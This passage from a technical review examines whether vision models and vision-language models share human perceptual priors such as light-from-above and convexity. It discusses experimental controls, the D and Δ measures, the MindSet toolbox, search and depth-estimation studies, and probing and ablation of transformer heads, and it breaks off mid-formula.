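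u = L(altered image) − L(original image).

A positive u means that the alteration made the image harder for the model to predict. Fukiage found that the errors for single images barely correlated with people's ratings of naturalness, with median correlations across 25 models between −0.20 and 0.24. For pairs of normal and altered faces, however, the median correlation between u and the drop in people's ratings was 0.75.

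This readout ranks images, not interpretations of them, so a lower error for discs with bright tops could reflect either of the two priors in the disc example.

### Controls and the errors they catch

A model can give the same answer as a person for reasons that have nothing to do with the illusion. Each of the usual controls catches one of those reasons. In the Müller-Lyer figure, they work like this:

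| Control | Change | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed inducers | Swap the fins between the two lines | Preference for a position or label |
| Removed inducers | Take the fins away | Recognition of the figure |
| Real difference | Make one line 10% longer | Inability to see the property |
| Untrained network | Show the figure to a network with random weights | Effects of architecture |
| New drawings | Vary sizes, colours and layout | Memorised pictures |

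A control image without inducers (the parts of a figure that cause the illusion) must still look broadly like the original figure, so that a model that answers by recognising the figure can recognise the control too. In the instruction-ladder study of 25 classical illusions, Watanabe found five figures whose control images drew the illusion answer, although these controls produce no illusion in people. Without the controls, all five figures would have looked like successes.

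A model that calls the Müller-Lyer lines equal may be immune to the fins, or it may call any two similar lines equal. Control images with a real difference in size help distinguish these cases. Watanabe included differences of 10% in control images for 11 illusions. Claude Haiku 5.5 with its thinking mode off picked the larger side 77% of the time, while the study's other three model settings did so at least 99% of the time. An answer of "same" from Haiku with thinking off is therefore weaker evidence that it is immune to an illusion.

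An untrained network has learned nothing, so any illusion it shows must come from its design or its random starting weights. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) tested whether a convolutional network treats separate fragments as parts of one closed shape. The trained network did, but it had already shown a weaker version of the effect before training, so only the difference can count as learned. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) repeats every test on three randomly initialised copies of the model and subtracts their effect from the trained model's. It also shuffles the pixels of each illusion, which preserves the colours but destroys their arrangement, so any effect that remains can't depend on the figure.

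New drawings prevent a model from matching a stored picture, but they don't stop it from recognising a famous type of figure and recalling what people say about it. A little-known illusion is a better safeguard. When Watanabe and colleagues asked four models to name the line-and-dots figure, none succeeded in 80 attempts, although the commercial models named classical illusions accurately. However, the correct dot is at the top of the column, so any error must be downwards, and a model that always answered "six" would appear to share the human bias. The researchers recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle.

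### D and Δ

Watanabe's instruction-ladder study combines these controls in two measures. The first, D, is for questions with two sides, such as which of two lines looks longer:

D = n(illusory side) / (n(illusory side) + n(other side)).

The counts combine equal numbers of normal and reversed images. Suppose a model answers "top" to 100 normal and 100 reversed Müller-Lyer figures. "Top" is the illusory side in only one of the two sets, so D = 100/200 = 0.5. D approaches 1 if the answers follow the fins and 0 if they consistently go against the illusion.

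D excludes "same" answers. A model that answered "same" to 190 of the 200 figures and named the illusory side for the other ten would have a D of 1, although it gave the illusion answer only 5% of the time. Watanabe therefore counts an effect only if at least 10% of the answers name a side.

Reversing the inducers does not help with some yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether a still pattern seems to move, people will answer "yes" to both versions. For these figures, Watanabe compares the illusion with its control:

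Δ = P(illusion answer | illusion image) − P(illusion answer | control image).

A model that reports movement in 95% of the illusions and 95% of the controls has a Δ of zero. Its answers give no evidence of an illusion, but they don't rule one out, because it answers "yes" to so many controls that it has almost no room to answer "yes" more often to the illusions.

### MindSet: Vision

Drawing all these versions takes work, and small differences between laboratories' drawings make results hard to compare. Biscione and colleagues built the MindSet: Vision toolbox so that laboratories could use the same images. It contains image sets for 30 psychological experiments on basic visual features, illusions and object recognition, most with around 5,000 images per condition. Researchers can use its code to generate more images with different sizes, colours or angles. The illusions include the Müller-Lyer,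 Ponzo, Ebbinghaus and Jastrow figures, the tilt illusion and two lightness illusions.

For most of the size illusions, the toolbox includes a "scrambled" set, which has the same parts arranged so that they don't produce the illusion. In the Müller-Lyer set, the fins are scattered around the canvas, away from the line. The experimenter trains a small decoder to estimate the line's length from the scrambled pictures, then tests it on the assembled figure. The decoder never trains on the assembled figure, so it can't learn to correct for the illusion. If the network is human-like, the decoder should overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate lines with inward fins. For lightness illusions, a small white arrow points at a pixel, and the decoder estimates how light that pixel is. The experimenter can then point the arrow at each of the two grey patches that people see as different.

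Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks. The illusion results were mostly unusable because the decoders were rarely accurate when the pictures changed from scrambled to assembled. Some estimates in the Jastrow test, which compares two curved shapes, were ten times the true size. Errors that large are more likely to come from the decoder than from an illusion, and the researchers suggest that their decoders may have been too simple or undertrained.

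They also warn against picking the layer with the largest effect. A network with dozens of layers gives researchers dozens of chances to find a human-like pattern, and thousands of test images make even a trivial difference statistically significant. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* avoids the first problem by choosing each network's layer by how well its probe works on photographs, before testing the probe on the synthetic shapes.

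The toolbox has no set of shaded bumps and dents, so researchers who study the light-from-above prior have to make their own.

### A model that answers "bump"

Suppose a vision-language model answers "bump" for 70 of 100 discs with bright tops and 70 of 100 discs with bright bottoms. Turning the disc upside down doesn't change how often the model answers "bump", so it shows no lighting assumption. The answers that fit light from above are "bump" for a bright top and "dent" for a bright bottom. The model gives 70 of the first and 30 of the second, so D = (70 + 30)/200 = 0.5, which also indicates no lighting assumption.

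With 100 discs of each kind, though, experimenters could miss a true difference of up to about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 4 points would take about 1,000 discs of each kind. The result would also mean less if both rates were 100%, because a strong convexity prior can hide a weaker lighting assumption when a model always gives its more probable answer. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities that the model assigns to "bump" and "dent", is therefore better than recording only its top choice.

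The 70% itself is harder to interpret. The odds of "bump" are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 in both orientations. Stone's method for separating the two priors then gives a light-from-above prior of 0.5, which means no preference, and a convexity prior of 0.7. But the method assumes that the answers reflect only the shape. If the model also favours the word "bump", and this multiplies the odds by W, then

odds of "bump" upright = W × C × A,

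odds of "bump" inverted = W × C / A.

Dividing the first line by the second cancels W, so W does not affect the conclusion about lighting. Multiplying them gives (W × C)², and more data from the same trials cannot separate W from C. For example, a model with a convexity prior of 0.7 and no word bias would give the same answers as a model with no convexity prior and a 2.33 to 1 bias towards the word "bump".

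To separate the two, the experimenter needs trials in which seeing a convex surface no longer leads to the word "bump", or in which there is no surface to see:

| Further trial | If the model has a convexity prior | If it only favours the word "bump" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether rain would run off the disc or collect in it | "Run off" for about 70% | No lean towards "run off" |
| Ask "Is it a bump?" and, separately, "Is it a dent?" | "Yes" to about 70% and 30% | "Yes" equally often to both |
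| Show plain grey with no disc, and allow "neither" | "Neither" | "Bump" remains common |

The question about rain follows the same idea as the honey game that Croydon and colleagues played with children. Changing the wording can introduce new preferences, so the experimenter should use several wordings and vary how the options appear. For example, *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of social bias, presents two options in both orders and with both assignments of letters. It runs each of the four versions three times and pools the answers so that preferences for a letter or a position average out.

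Rendered bumps and dents with clear outlines and cast shadows would provide the real difference. If the model calls 70% of the bumps and 70% of the dents "bump", it is not using the shape at all. If it labels nearly all of them correctly, it can tell bumps from dents and knows the words, but it may still default to "bump" when the shading is ambiguous, as LLaVA defaulted to "A" when the questions were hard.

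The answer may be some of each. If the model answers "run off" for 60% of the ambiguous discs, and swapping and rewording the options changes nothing, the odds of a convex interpretation are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which corresponds to a convexity prior of 0.6. The remaining factor, 2.33/1.5 = 1.56, is the model's preference for the word "bump".

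## Do vision models assume that light comes from above?

No published study appears to have given a vision model the standard human test, in which a shaded figure turns through a full circle and the observer answers "convex" or "concave" at each angle. The existing evidence is less direct and comes from a visual search experiment, a few ambiguous pictures shown to shape-estimating networks, and one experiment that changed the lighting in a network's training images.

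### Finding the odd sphere

*I Spy with My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) adapted the search task with shaded discs for vision-language models. Each picture showed grey discs scattered over a grey background, with one target disc and 0 to 17 distractors shaded the opposite way from the target. The model had to name the quarter of the picture that contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

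The main comparison covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. Ninety people took part in the study, 30 of them in the lighting task. They saw each picture for 1.5 seconds, because people with more time make too few errors for a useful comparison.

| Target appears lit from | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.2 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | 91% | 73% | 43% | 50% |
| Above | 81% | 55% | 33% | 51% |
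| Right | 67% | 43% | 30% | 38% |
| Left | 63% | 38% | 30% | 44% |

The models' figures are averages of their accuracy in the four quarters. Like people, all three models did better with vertical shading than with horizontal shading. GPT-4o and Claude, but not Llama, also matched people in finding targets lit from below more often than targets lit from above.

The comparison between "below" and "above" controls for the contrast between the target and its neighbours. Turning a picture of one bottom-lit disc among top-lit discs upside down produces a picture of one top-lit disc among bottom-lit discs, with the same contrast. A system that treated all orientations alike would therefore score equally on the two conditions, but GPT-4o's scores differed by 18 percentage points.

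An assumption of overhead light would explain the direction of the difference. People generally find an unusual item among ordinary ones more easily than an ordinary item among unusual ones. If discs lit from above are ordinary, a single disc lit from below should stand out. The effect of adding distractors also fits this explanation. With more of them, GPT-4o became slightly more accurate at finding bottom-lit targets and slightly less accurate at finding top-lit ones, where each added distractor was itself unusual.

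However, nobody asked the models whether anything was convex or concave. The prompt described the discs as spheres, one of them lit from the opposite direction, and the human participants received similar instructions. In the rotation experiments with people, the evidence for the assumption about light is that a bump starts to look like a dent. This task could not produce that evidence because the instructions ruled out dents. A model could do the whole task by checking which end of each disc was bright, without treating any disc as a solid object.

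A simpler kind of learning could produce the same result. Many photographs have a bright sky above darker ground, and designers often put the highlight at the top of an icon or a button. A network that learned from such pictures might treat a bright-bottomed gradient as unusual even if it had never connected shading with depth. To check this, researchers could repeat the search with discs split into a plain light half and a plain dark half, which give people little impression of depth. If GPT-4o still found the bright-bottomed targets more easily, the cause would probably be the arrangement of brightness rather than an assumption about lighting.

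The models also gave some answers much more often than others. Claude chose the bottom-left quarter on 61% to 68% of trials, and GPT-4o chose the bottom-right quarter on more than half of the trials with horizontal shading. Since the targets were spread about evenly over the four quarters, this bias pulls every score towards 25% and shrinks the differences between conditions, but it can't easily create them. When Burden and colleagues asked for coordinates instead of a quarter, GPT-4o and Claude also located bottom-lit targets most precisely.

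In a separate analysis, the researchers trained probes on Llama's activations and could decode lighting information only from the later layers. This shows that Llama encodes the shading, but it doesn't show which lighting direction, if any, the model assumes.

All of these models date from 2024. Burden and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller Llama 3.2 11B, which mostly scored close to chance, so the human-like pattern appeared only in models that were good enough to do the task. Much stronger models might make so few errors that accuracy no longer reveals a difference. Later work, such as *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), also compares visual search in people and models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of reasoning tokens a model generates as a counterpart to human reaction time. A measure like this could show whether a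 model needs more reasoning to find top-lit targets among the shaded discs, even when it always finds them.

### Ambiguous shading and depth estimators

A depth estimator is a network that predicts how far each point in a picture is from the camera. An experimenter can tell from these distances whether the network has predicted a bump or a dent without asking it a question, so a preference for the word "bump" can't affect the result.

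Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024), in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, made shaded pictures that each fit both a convex and a concave shape, and tested several existing networks on them. Two of the networks, Marigold and Wonder3D, derive from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Wonder3D predicts which way each part of a surface faces instead of its distance. Han and colleagues report that both networks tended to produce the shape that fits light from above. For two of the four pictures, for example, they tended to produce a hollow shape, while Depth Anything, a depth estimator trained on 62 million images, produced a convex one.

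The networks disagreed in the same way about a rendered picture of cobbles lit from below. Marigold and Wonder3D turned the raised cobbles into dents, as we would expect from a person who assumes overhead light, but Depth Anything correctly showed them as bumps. An older program called SIRFS also produced dents, but its designers had given it explicit priors about lighting, so its error isn't evidence of what a network learns from images.

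These results come closer to the human test than the search experiment does. If Marigold weighs a convexity prior c against a light-from-above prior a, as in the disc example, then its prediction of a dent where there is a bottom-lit bump implies that a is greater than c. Depth Anything's output could mean that the network makes no assumption about light, or that a stronger preference for convex shapes hides the assumption, as often happens when people look at a single shaded object.

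Turning the pictures upside down would help to decide between these explanations. It would also rule out the possibility that Marigold and Wonder3D are simply biased towards hollow shapes in pictures of this kind. The two networks sometimes behave as if light came from above, but with only a handful of pictures and no full set of rotations, we can't estimate how strong this tendency is or which direction it centres on.

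*Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) asked vision-language models to choose between "convex" and "concave", but it used texture as the cue instead of shading. Its pictures showed two flat, polka-dotted surfaces joined in a fold. The dots change in size and shape as each surface slants away from the viewer, which reveals whether the fold points outward or inward. The models failed at judging slant from this texture. An experiment that replaced the dots with shading would therefore need control images with an unmistakable bump or dent, to check that the models could answer the question at all.

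### Craters that look like hills

The ambiguity of shading can lead people to misread aerial photographs. Maps usually have north at the top, and in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere the sun shines from the south. An aerial photograph with north at the top is therefore lit from the bottom of the picture, and people who assume overhead light may see valleys as ridges and craters as hills. Cartographers call this relief inversion. Such photographs would make a good test for depth estimators, because elevation data can show whether a network has confused high ground with low.

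Han and colleagues tested several models on two satellite images of craters on Mars. Their own network, which can produce different shapes for the same image, gave both a crater and a mountain for each image. Marigold, Wonder3D and Depth Anything each gave only one of the two, and Marigold and Wonder3D did so across 25 attempts. This consistency could come from an assumption about light or about shape, and two images are too few to tell which.

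Later projects have estimated relief on the Moon and Mars with larger sets of images. *LuMon* (2026), a benchmark for depth estimation on the Moon, found that craters were the hardest kind of terrain. A network fine-tuned on lunar images estimated depth to within about 25% of the true value at 87% of points, compared with 45% for the next best network. *MarsFM* (2026) estimates relief from single orbital images of Mars and compares its estimates with elevation data from stereo pairs. Its discussion of a cratered patch notes that, as with the shaded disc, image texture alone cannot identify the correct relief.

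Relief inversion can be detected by correlating the estimated and true heights within each crater. The correlation would be positive if the network gave the crater the right form but too little depth, close to zero if the estimate was shapeless, and negative if the network turned the crater into a hill. A low accuracy score does not separate these cases, because flattening a crater and turning it into a hill both produce large errors. If negative correlations were common when the sunlight came from the bottom of the image and rare when the same image was upside down, the network would be making the same mistake people do.

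### Changing the light in the training images

The networks discussed so far were already trained, and their training images differed in many ways. Even if one of them showed a clear preference for overhead light, the source of that preference would be unclear. To investigate this, Han and colleagues trained two versions of their own small network on different mixtures of lighting.

The network takes a grey image and estimates which way each part of the surface faces. It learned from about 8,000 rendered images of 400 everyday objects, each paired with the correct surface directions. It uses the same diffusion design as many image generators but produces a surface instead of a picture. It works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels and adjusts them until they fit together. Each run starts from different noise, so the same ambiguous image can produce a bump on one run and a dent on the next. Repeating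 the process many times shows how often the network produces each interpretation.

Both versions learned from the same shapes, but the light came from above and below equally often in Model A's training images and from above in 80% of Model B's. The researchers' main training procedure includes a step that pairs many patches with both their true shape and its hollow or bulging counterpart. They left that step out here. It would have taught the network to treat the two shapes as equally likely, whatever the lighting.

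They then ran each version 50 times on one ambiguous picture, which people usually see as concave. Model A gave a fairly even mixture of convex and concave shapes, while Model B produced the concave shape more often.

Bayes' theorem predicts this shift. Like the disc with a bright bottom, the picture fits either a concave shape lit from above or a convex shape lit from below, so more frequent light from above makes the concave shape more probable. If convex and concave shapes were equally common in the training images, a network that reproduced the training frequencies would choose the concave shape on 50% of runs with Model A's lighting and on 80% with Model B's. If 60% of the training shapes were convex, the figures would be 40% and 73%. Han and colleagues report the direction of the shift but not percentages, so we can't tell how closely their networks followed the training frequencies.

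This experiment is the most direct evidence that a network can learn from its training images to assume overhead light. The researchers deliberately changed only the lighting, and the network's interpretations shifted in the predicted direction. Because the network's output was a shape, the experiment avoids the main weakness of the search experiment. Familiarity with bright-topped objects alone would give no reason to expect more dents.

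The evidence is still limited. Han and colleagues tested one picture, and they describe how people see it when it is rotated but not how Model B responds. If Model B assumes that light comes from above, it should favour the convex shape in the rotated picture, but if it has a general bias towards concave shapes, rotation should make no difference. They also compared only one network of each kind. Two networks trained on identical data can differ by chance, so training several of each kind would make the result more reliable.

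It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. The training images showed matte objects under a single light, without cast shadows, and each image was labeled with the correct shape. A vision-language model learns mostly from photographs and text, and captions rarely mention which way a surface curves. Even if most of those photographs are lit from above, the model might never learn to use that regularity to judge shape.

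### Consistent light and overhead light

Other experiments test whether models notice inconsistent lighting within a scene. Expecting consistent light is different from expecting light from above. Suppose a picture shows four shaded circles, one of them shaded in the opposite direction to the rest. Each circle could be a bump or a dent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. People expect one light to account for all four circles, so they see only two of these combinations. Either the odd circle is a bump and the others are dents, or the reverse. The expectation of overhead light then favours one of the two.

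A system can assume that light comes from a single direction without assuming that it comes from above. The main network that Han and colleagues built has no built-in preference for any direction. It estimates where the light comes from at each patch, and flips patches in the minority between convex and concave to agree with the majority. With this step switched on, the network produces the same two interpretations as people, but without it each circle can flip independently of the others.

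Fukiage measured how well image and video generators detect inconsistent light by how much their prediction error rose from an original scene to an altered one. The 288 pairs of rendered scenes had three kinds of alteration. Mirroring the floor swapped two objects' shadows in some scenes and their reflections in others. Mirroring the middle object in a row of three made its shading inconsistent with that of its neighbours. People rated how natural each version looked.

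Across the 25 generators, the median correlation between the rise in prediction error and the drop in people's ratings was 0.33. The video generator Wan2.1 14B had the highest, at 0.64. The best generators and people were also insensitive to some of the same errors. Swapping shadows had a large effect on both for teapots, whose spouts point in a clear direction, and a much smaller effect for a figure whose outline was nearly the same in both orientations. But people objected strongly to small errors in the colour of a reflection, which barely raised the generators' prediction errors.

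When Fukiage mirrored the middle object, the prediction error also rose on the untouched objects beside it. This suggests that the generators relate one object's lighting to that of others. The human ratings for this alteration are less certain than the rest, because 36 of the 52 people who judged it failed a check of whether their answers were consistent.

None of these alterations tests for an assumption of overhead light. Each one swaps left and right, and the light stays above the objects in both versions of the scene. A generator that had no preference between light from above and light from below could produce the same results. To test for the preference, an experimenter could render the same bumps under both kinds of light and calculate

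u = L(lit from below) − L(lit from above).

A positive average would mean that scenes lit from below are harder for the generator to predict. The bumps would need clear outlines or cast shadows that identify them as bumps.

Vision-language models do much worse than people at judging whether light is consistent. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did the Light Come From?*, built a test called ShadowBench from 458 photographs of objects with shadows on the ground. They tested 19 open models along with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on each of these tasks:

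| Task | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a visible shadow points left, down or right | 33% | 89% | 93% |
| Say where the shadow would fall after the researchers removed it | 33% | 51% | 86% |
| Choose between the correct picture and one with the object and shadow mirrored | 50% | 63% | 91% |

To do the second task, a model has to work out the direction of the light from other shadows, the sky or the shading of nearby surfaces. Most of the open models scored within a few points of chance, and 14 of the 19 gave the same direction for at least 80% of the photographs. Telling the models to reason step by step, or which cues to use, made almost no difference. The open models were better at detecting missing shadows, choosing correctly about 80% of the time when one picture had the correct shadow and the other had none.

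An image generator did better at placing the missing shadow. Morita and colleagues had each open model ask the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to add a shadow, without saying where it should fall. The same model then read the shadow's direction in the edited picture. Average accuracy rose from 36% to 59%, and three people judged the direction correct in 86% of the editor's pictures. When the researchers added shadows with random directions instead, accuracy fell back to chance, so the improvement came from where the editor placed the shadows. Morita and colleagues suggest that a generator has to learn where shadows fall to reproduce photographs, whereas a model that learns to answer in text can often manage without this knowledge.

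ShadowBench does not vary the height of the light either. All its shadows lie on the ground, which requires light from above, and a shadow that points down the picture means the light is behind the object. A model could score at chance or at 100% whether it strongly prefers overhead light in ambiguous pictures or has no such preference.

Morita and colleagues list the most common answer that eight of the stronger models gave when they couldn't work out the direction, and for seven of them it was "right". A shadow on the right implies a light on the left, which matches the leftward lean that most experiments find in people, but a preference for the word "right" would produce the same answers. Asking where the light is, instead of where the shadow would fall, could separate the two explanations. A model that expects light from the left would switch to "left", while one that favours the word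 would keep answering "right".

A learned assumption about lighting could also have more influence on a model that uses lighting cues poorly. In people, cues from the surroundings easily override the assumption that light comes from above. Morgenstern, Murray and Harris (2011), in *The human visual system's assumption that light comes from above is weak*, point out that most images contain cues that contradict it, such as shadows that indicate oblique light. If vision-language models have learned a similar assumption but miss these cues, it could mislead them in ordinary photographs that people would interpret without difficulty.

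## Do vision models prefer convex shapes?

Researchers have tested dozens of networks for the figure convexity preference, the tendency to treat the convex side of a contour as the object. They have much less evidence about the surface convexity prior, the tendency to read an ambiguous surface as bulging outward.

### Early evidence from masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder learns by predicting the missing pixels in photographs with many patches hidden, without labels showing where the objects are. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines the activations of one such network, a vision transformer, for signs that it still separates objects from backgrounds.

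At each position in an image, the network produces a list of activations. The researchers found the direction along which these lists varied most, the first principal component, and calculated each position's value along it. In photographs, objects had mostly negative values and backgrounds mostly positive ones. When the researchers showed the network pictures in which a convex region met a concave one, the convex regions had values typical of objects and the concave regions had values typical of backgrounds.

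This evidence rests on three pictures. Some of the convex regions were recognisable, including half a face and a man, and a network trained on photographs might mark a face as an object whatever the shape of its outline. When Li and colleagues added borders to the pictures, the network marked the same region as the object in two of them and switched regions in the third. They take the reversal as a sign that the network uses the whole picture, as people do. But a border can also enclose a region that previously ran off the edge, and people tend to see enclosed regions as objects too. From these three pictures, we can't separate the effects of recognisability and enclosure from the effect of convexity.

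### Random arcs in 25 transformers

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* used unrecognisable shapes. The researchers divided each image into two regions with a parabolic arc, v = ku² + c, turned to a random angle. They filled the regions with random textures or colours, then swapped the fillings so that neither region had a characteristic appearance. The convex region covered 20% to 30% of the area in half of the images and 70% to 80% in the rest.

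The researchers trained linear probes to label patches as object or background in photographs that each showed one dominant object. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the arcs. If a network represents convex regions the way it represents photographed objects, the probe should label the convex side "object".

The best network, BEiT-3-L, produced the expected label for 73% of patches. The median for the 25 networks was 63%, and the weakest reached 56%. Several simpler explanations predict lower scores:

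- Photographers tend to place objects near the centre. A rule that used only a patch's position, based on where objects appeared in the photographs, scored 80% on photographs but 53% on arcs.
- Objects and backgrounds differ in size. A rule that received the exact regions and chose between them by area scored 92% on photographs but 55% on arcs.
- A transformer's design might separate objects from backgrounds without any training. On photographs, probes of networks with random weights did much worse than probes of the trained networks.

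The 18-point difference between BEiT-3-L and the area rule is therefore good evidence of a learned preference. The weakest network beat the best simple rule by only half a point, so there is little evidence that it learned one.

The researchers also trained new probes directly on the arcs, and BEiT-3-L's score rose from 73% to 98%. They made the same comparison for other cues:

| Test pictures | Best simple rule | BEiT-3-L, probe trained on photographs | BEiT-3-L, probe trained on similar pictures |
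|---|---|---|---|
| Random shape surrounded by background | 72% | 99% | 100% |
| Convex and concave sides of an arc | 55% | 73% | 98% |
| Stripes with parallel edges | 63% | 64% | 92% |
| Symmetric and asymmetric columns | 52% | 50% | 80% |

The 98% score shows that the activations contain nearly complete information about which side is convex, but it does not measure a preference. A probe trained to call the concave side "object" would also have scored 98%, because reversing the signs of a probe's weights reverses all its answers.

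The 73% measures how closely that information is tied to the difference between objects and backgrounds. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The photograph-trained probe would score about 98% on the arcs if "convex rather than concave" and "object rather than background" lay along the same direction, and about 50% if the two directions were unrelated. BEiT-3-L's score is about halfway between.

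The gap may come partly from the photographs used to train the probe. When a picture shows one complete object, the background usually surrounds it, so a probe can do well by using that cue and making little use of convexity. Probes trained on photographs of objects that run off the edge of the frame might score higher on the arcs. The arcs' unfamiliar look probably doesn't explain the gap, because the same photograph-trained probe reached 99% on surrounded shapes with equally artificial textures.

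*Perceptual representation and effectiveness of local figure–ground cues in natural contours* suggests that people may also rely more on enclosure than on convexity. The resemblance to the networks is loose, though, because that experiment used small pieces of contour and the networks were given whole images.

The networks' preference is also erratic. Each probe gives a probability for every patch, and the researchers scored these with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a probe that always gave 50% would score log 2, or 0.693. Only BEiT-3-L's photograph-trained probe did better than that on the arcs, with 0.683. The others all did worse, including one that labelled 62% of patches correctly but scored 1.413. The probes were often confident about the wrong side, so an accuracy of 73% does not mean a network gives the convex side a prior probability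 of 0.73.

The networks' higher percentage does not show that they have a stronger preference than people. In Peterson and Campbell's experiments, people who saw two regions chose the convex side on only 49% to 55% of trials, depending on the delay before the patterned image. The human percentage counts choices between whole regions, whereas the networks' percentage counts patches, and a probe can label one region partly "object" and partly "background". The researchers who tested the networks did not test people on the arcs, and they make no strong claims about similarity to human vision. A closer comparison would also add more regions to the networks' pictures, since extra regions can strengthen the preference in people.

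Networks that learned by filling in hidden patches, or by matching images with text, showed a stronger preference for convex shapes than networks trained to recognise objects. Larger networks had somewhat higher scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some networks, later layers favoured the convex side more than the layer the researchers had selected using photographs, so the published scores may understate those networks' preference.

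### BEiT and the hidden notch

The probes show what information a network's activations contain, but not whether the network uses it. Arnold and Gröbner instead studied a network's behavior. They tested how BEiT, an earlier relative of BEiT-3, fills in the hidden notches of 10,000 black darts that varied in position, size, orientation and angles.

For each dart S, the researchers calculated the convex hull H(S), which is the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around it. The hull of a dart is a triangle, and the region to hide is the part of the triangle that the dart does not cover:

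M = H(S) \ S.

They masked the patches that covered this region, and BEiT usually favoured filling them with black, which completed the triangle.

The next step was to find out which parts of the network produced this choice. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each patch, and each of its components adds something to that list. BEiT's final scores for the possible fillings depend on the sum. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the researchers could therefore calculate how much each component c contributed to the choice between black and white:

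attribution(c) = o_c · w_black − o_c · w_white,

where o_c is what the component adds, and w_black and w_white are the weights that convert the running list into scores for black and white fillings. A positive result favours the triangle, and a negative one favours the notch.

The running total stayed close to neutral through the early and middle layers. It moved clearly towards the triangle only in the last layer, and the size of that move varied widely between darts. The researchers also examined the attention heads, the units in each layer that pass information between patches. Most early heads contributed almost nothing to either side, but one head in the first layer consistently gave a small push towards the triangle. Heads in later layers made larger contributions in both directions. At least one pushed strongly towards the notch, but together they favoured the triangle.

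Finally, the researchers multiplied the output of several individual heads by a number α, trying values from −2 to 2. An α of 1 leaves a head unchanged, and 0 switches it off. When they set α to 0.3 for the first-layer head, BEiT's predictions moved from resembling the triangle to resembling the dart, and its reconstructions kept the notch.

This is causal evidence that BEiT's choice depends on the head. Since the head's direct contribution was small, most of its effect must come from how it changes the input to later layers. Arnold and Gröbner conclude that the head introduces an early bias towards convexity, which later layers amplify.

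The head could also have a more general function, such as spreading the colour of visible patches into hidden ones. Scaling it down would then restore the notch without affecting any preference specific to convex shapes. One test would be to set α to 0.3 and see how BEiT fills gaps in ordinary photographs. Scaling randomly chosen heads would also show how unusual the effect is. The researchers acknowledge that they studied one network and only artificial shapes.

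### Convexity or a simpler outline?

Even without the question about the head, the triangle has several advantages over the dart. It has fewer corners (three instead of four) and a shorter outline, because one straight side replaces the two sides of the notch. Filling the notch with black also matches the colour along two of the notch's three sides. A network that favoured few corners, short outlines or the nearest colour would therefore fill the notch even if it had no preference for convexity itself.

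The task also differs from the human test of figure convexity, in which viewers see a contour and decide which side of it is the object. In the dart experiment, the black shape is the object in both completions, and the network's output determines where the shape's contour runs. A bias toward convex objects could affect a network's answers to both problems, but the dart experiment tests only where it places the contour.

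*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) hid the place where one arm of a cross would be and had a masked autoencoder fill it in. A straight edge would give a simpler outline with fewer inward corners, while restoring the arm would make the cross symmetric. The network restored the arm. Across 72 versions of the picture, its mean squared error was 0.05 against the complete cross and 0.22 against the straight edge. Half of the versions had reversed contrast, so a preference for black or white can't explain the result.

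This network evidently doesn't always choose the most convex or the simplest completion, since in the cross, symmetry favoured the arm and outweighed both convexity and simplicity. A symmetric dart stays symmetric whether or not its notch is filled, so symmetry favours neither completion. Weaker preferences for convexity, simplicity or the nearest colour could then determine the result. The cross doesn't show which of these preferences matters in BEiT, partly because BEiT is a different network.

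The preference for the complete cross also depended on the training images. The researchers continued training copies of the network on 100,000 scrambled images, which kept much of the texture of photographs but not their overall structure. These copies then drew the straight edge, with an error of 0.007 compared with 0.25 for the complete cross. Copies trained further on the original photographs still preferred the complete cross. Someone who tested only the copies trained on scrambled images might conclude that they preferred convex shapes, when in fact they had come to rely more on the nearest edges.

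To isolate convexity, an experimenter needs two equally simple completions. An edge that curves outward and its mirror image, which curves inward, come close. Li and colleagues used such edges in variants of the Kanizsa square, in which four discs with missing wedges make people see the outline of a square that isn't there. By changing the wedges, they made the implied edges curve inward, run straight or curve outward. After further training on photographs, the network's completions broadly followed all three shapes. If the network preferred convexity, it would systematically make inward curves too shallow and outward curves too deep. The published averages combine the different edges, so they don't show whether this happened.

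For the darts, the simplest control would be to reverse the colours. If BEiT filled the notch in a white dart with white, a general preference for black could not be the cause. Varying the depth of the notch would also help. Black borders just over half of a shallow notch's edge and a larger share of a deep one's, so a network that continues the nearest colour should fill deep notches more reliably. Arnold and Gröbner suggest that the strength of BEiT's preference depends on the dart's geometry, such as the sharpness of its angles. That would be consistent with BEiT continuing the nearest colour, but does not establish it.

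### Ridges and valleys

The experiments on outlines used flat shapes and did not test depth. *Anchored, Not Graded* tested vision-language models on folded surfaces covered in polka dots. The models had to judge whether each fold pointed towards the viewer, like a ridge, or away, like a valley, and how steeply the surfaces slanted. The study compared the models with people and with convolutional networks from earlier experiments.

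People judge such surfaces to be much flatter than they are. Their estimates average about 56% of the true slant, so a surface slanted by 50° looks slanted by about 28°. They also judge convex folds to be steeper than concave folds with the same slant.

This asymmetry may look like a sign of the surface convexity prior, but it concerns how steep a fold looks, not which way it points. It could also arise without any assumption about convexity. The stretching of the dots depends directly on optical slant, the surface's slant relative to the line of sight. For a surface with physical slant ρ in a picture with field of view F, the study's formula gives

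optical slant = ρ + F/4 for a convex fold, and

optical slant = ρ − F/4 for a concave fold.

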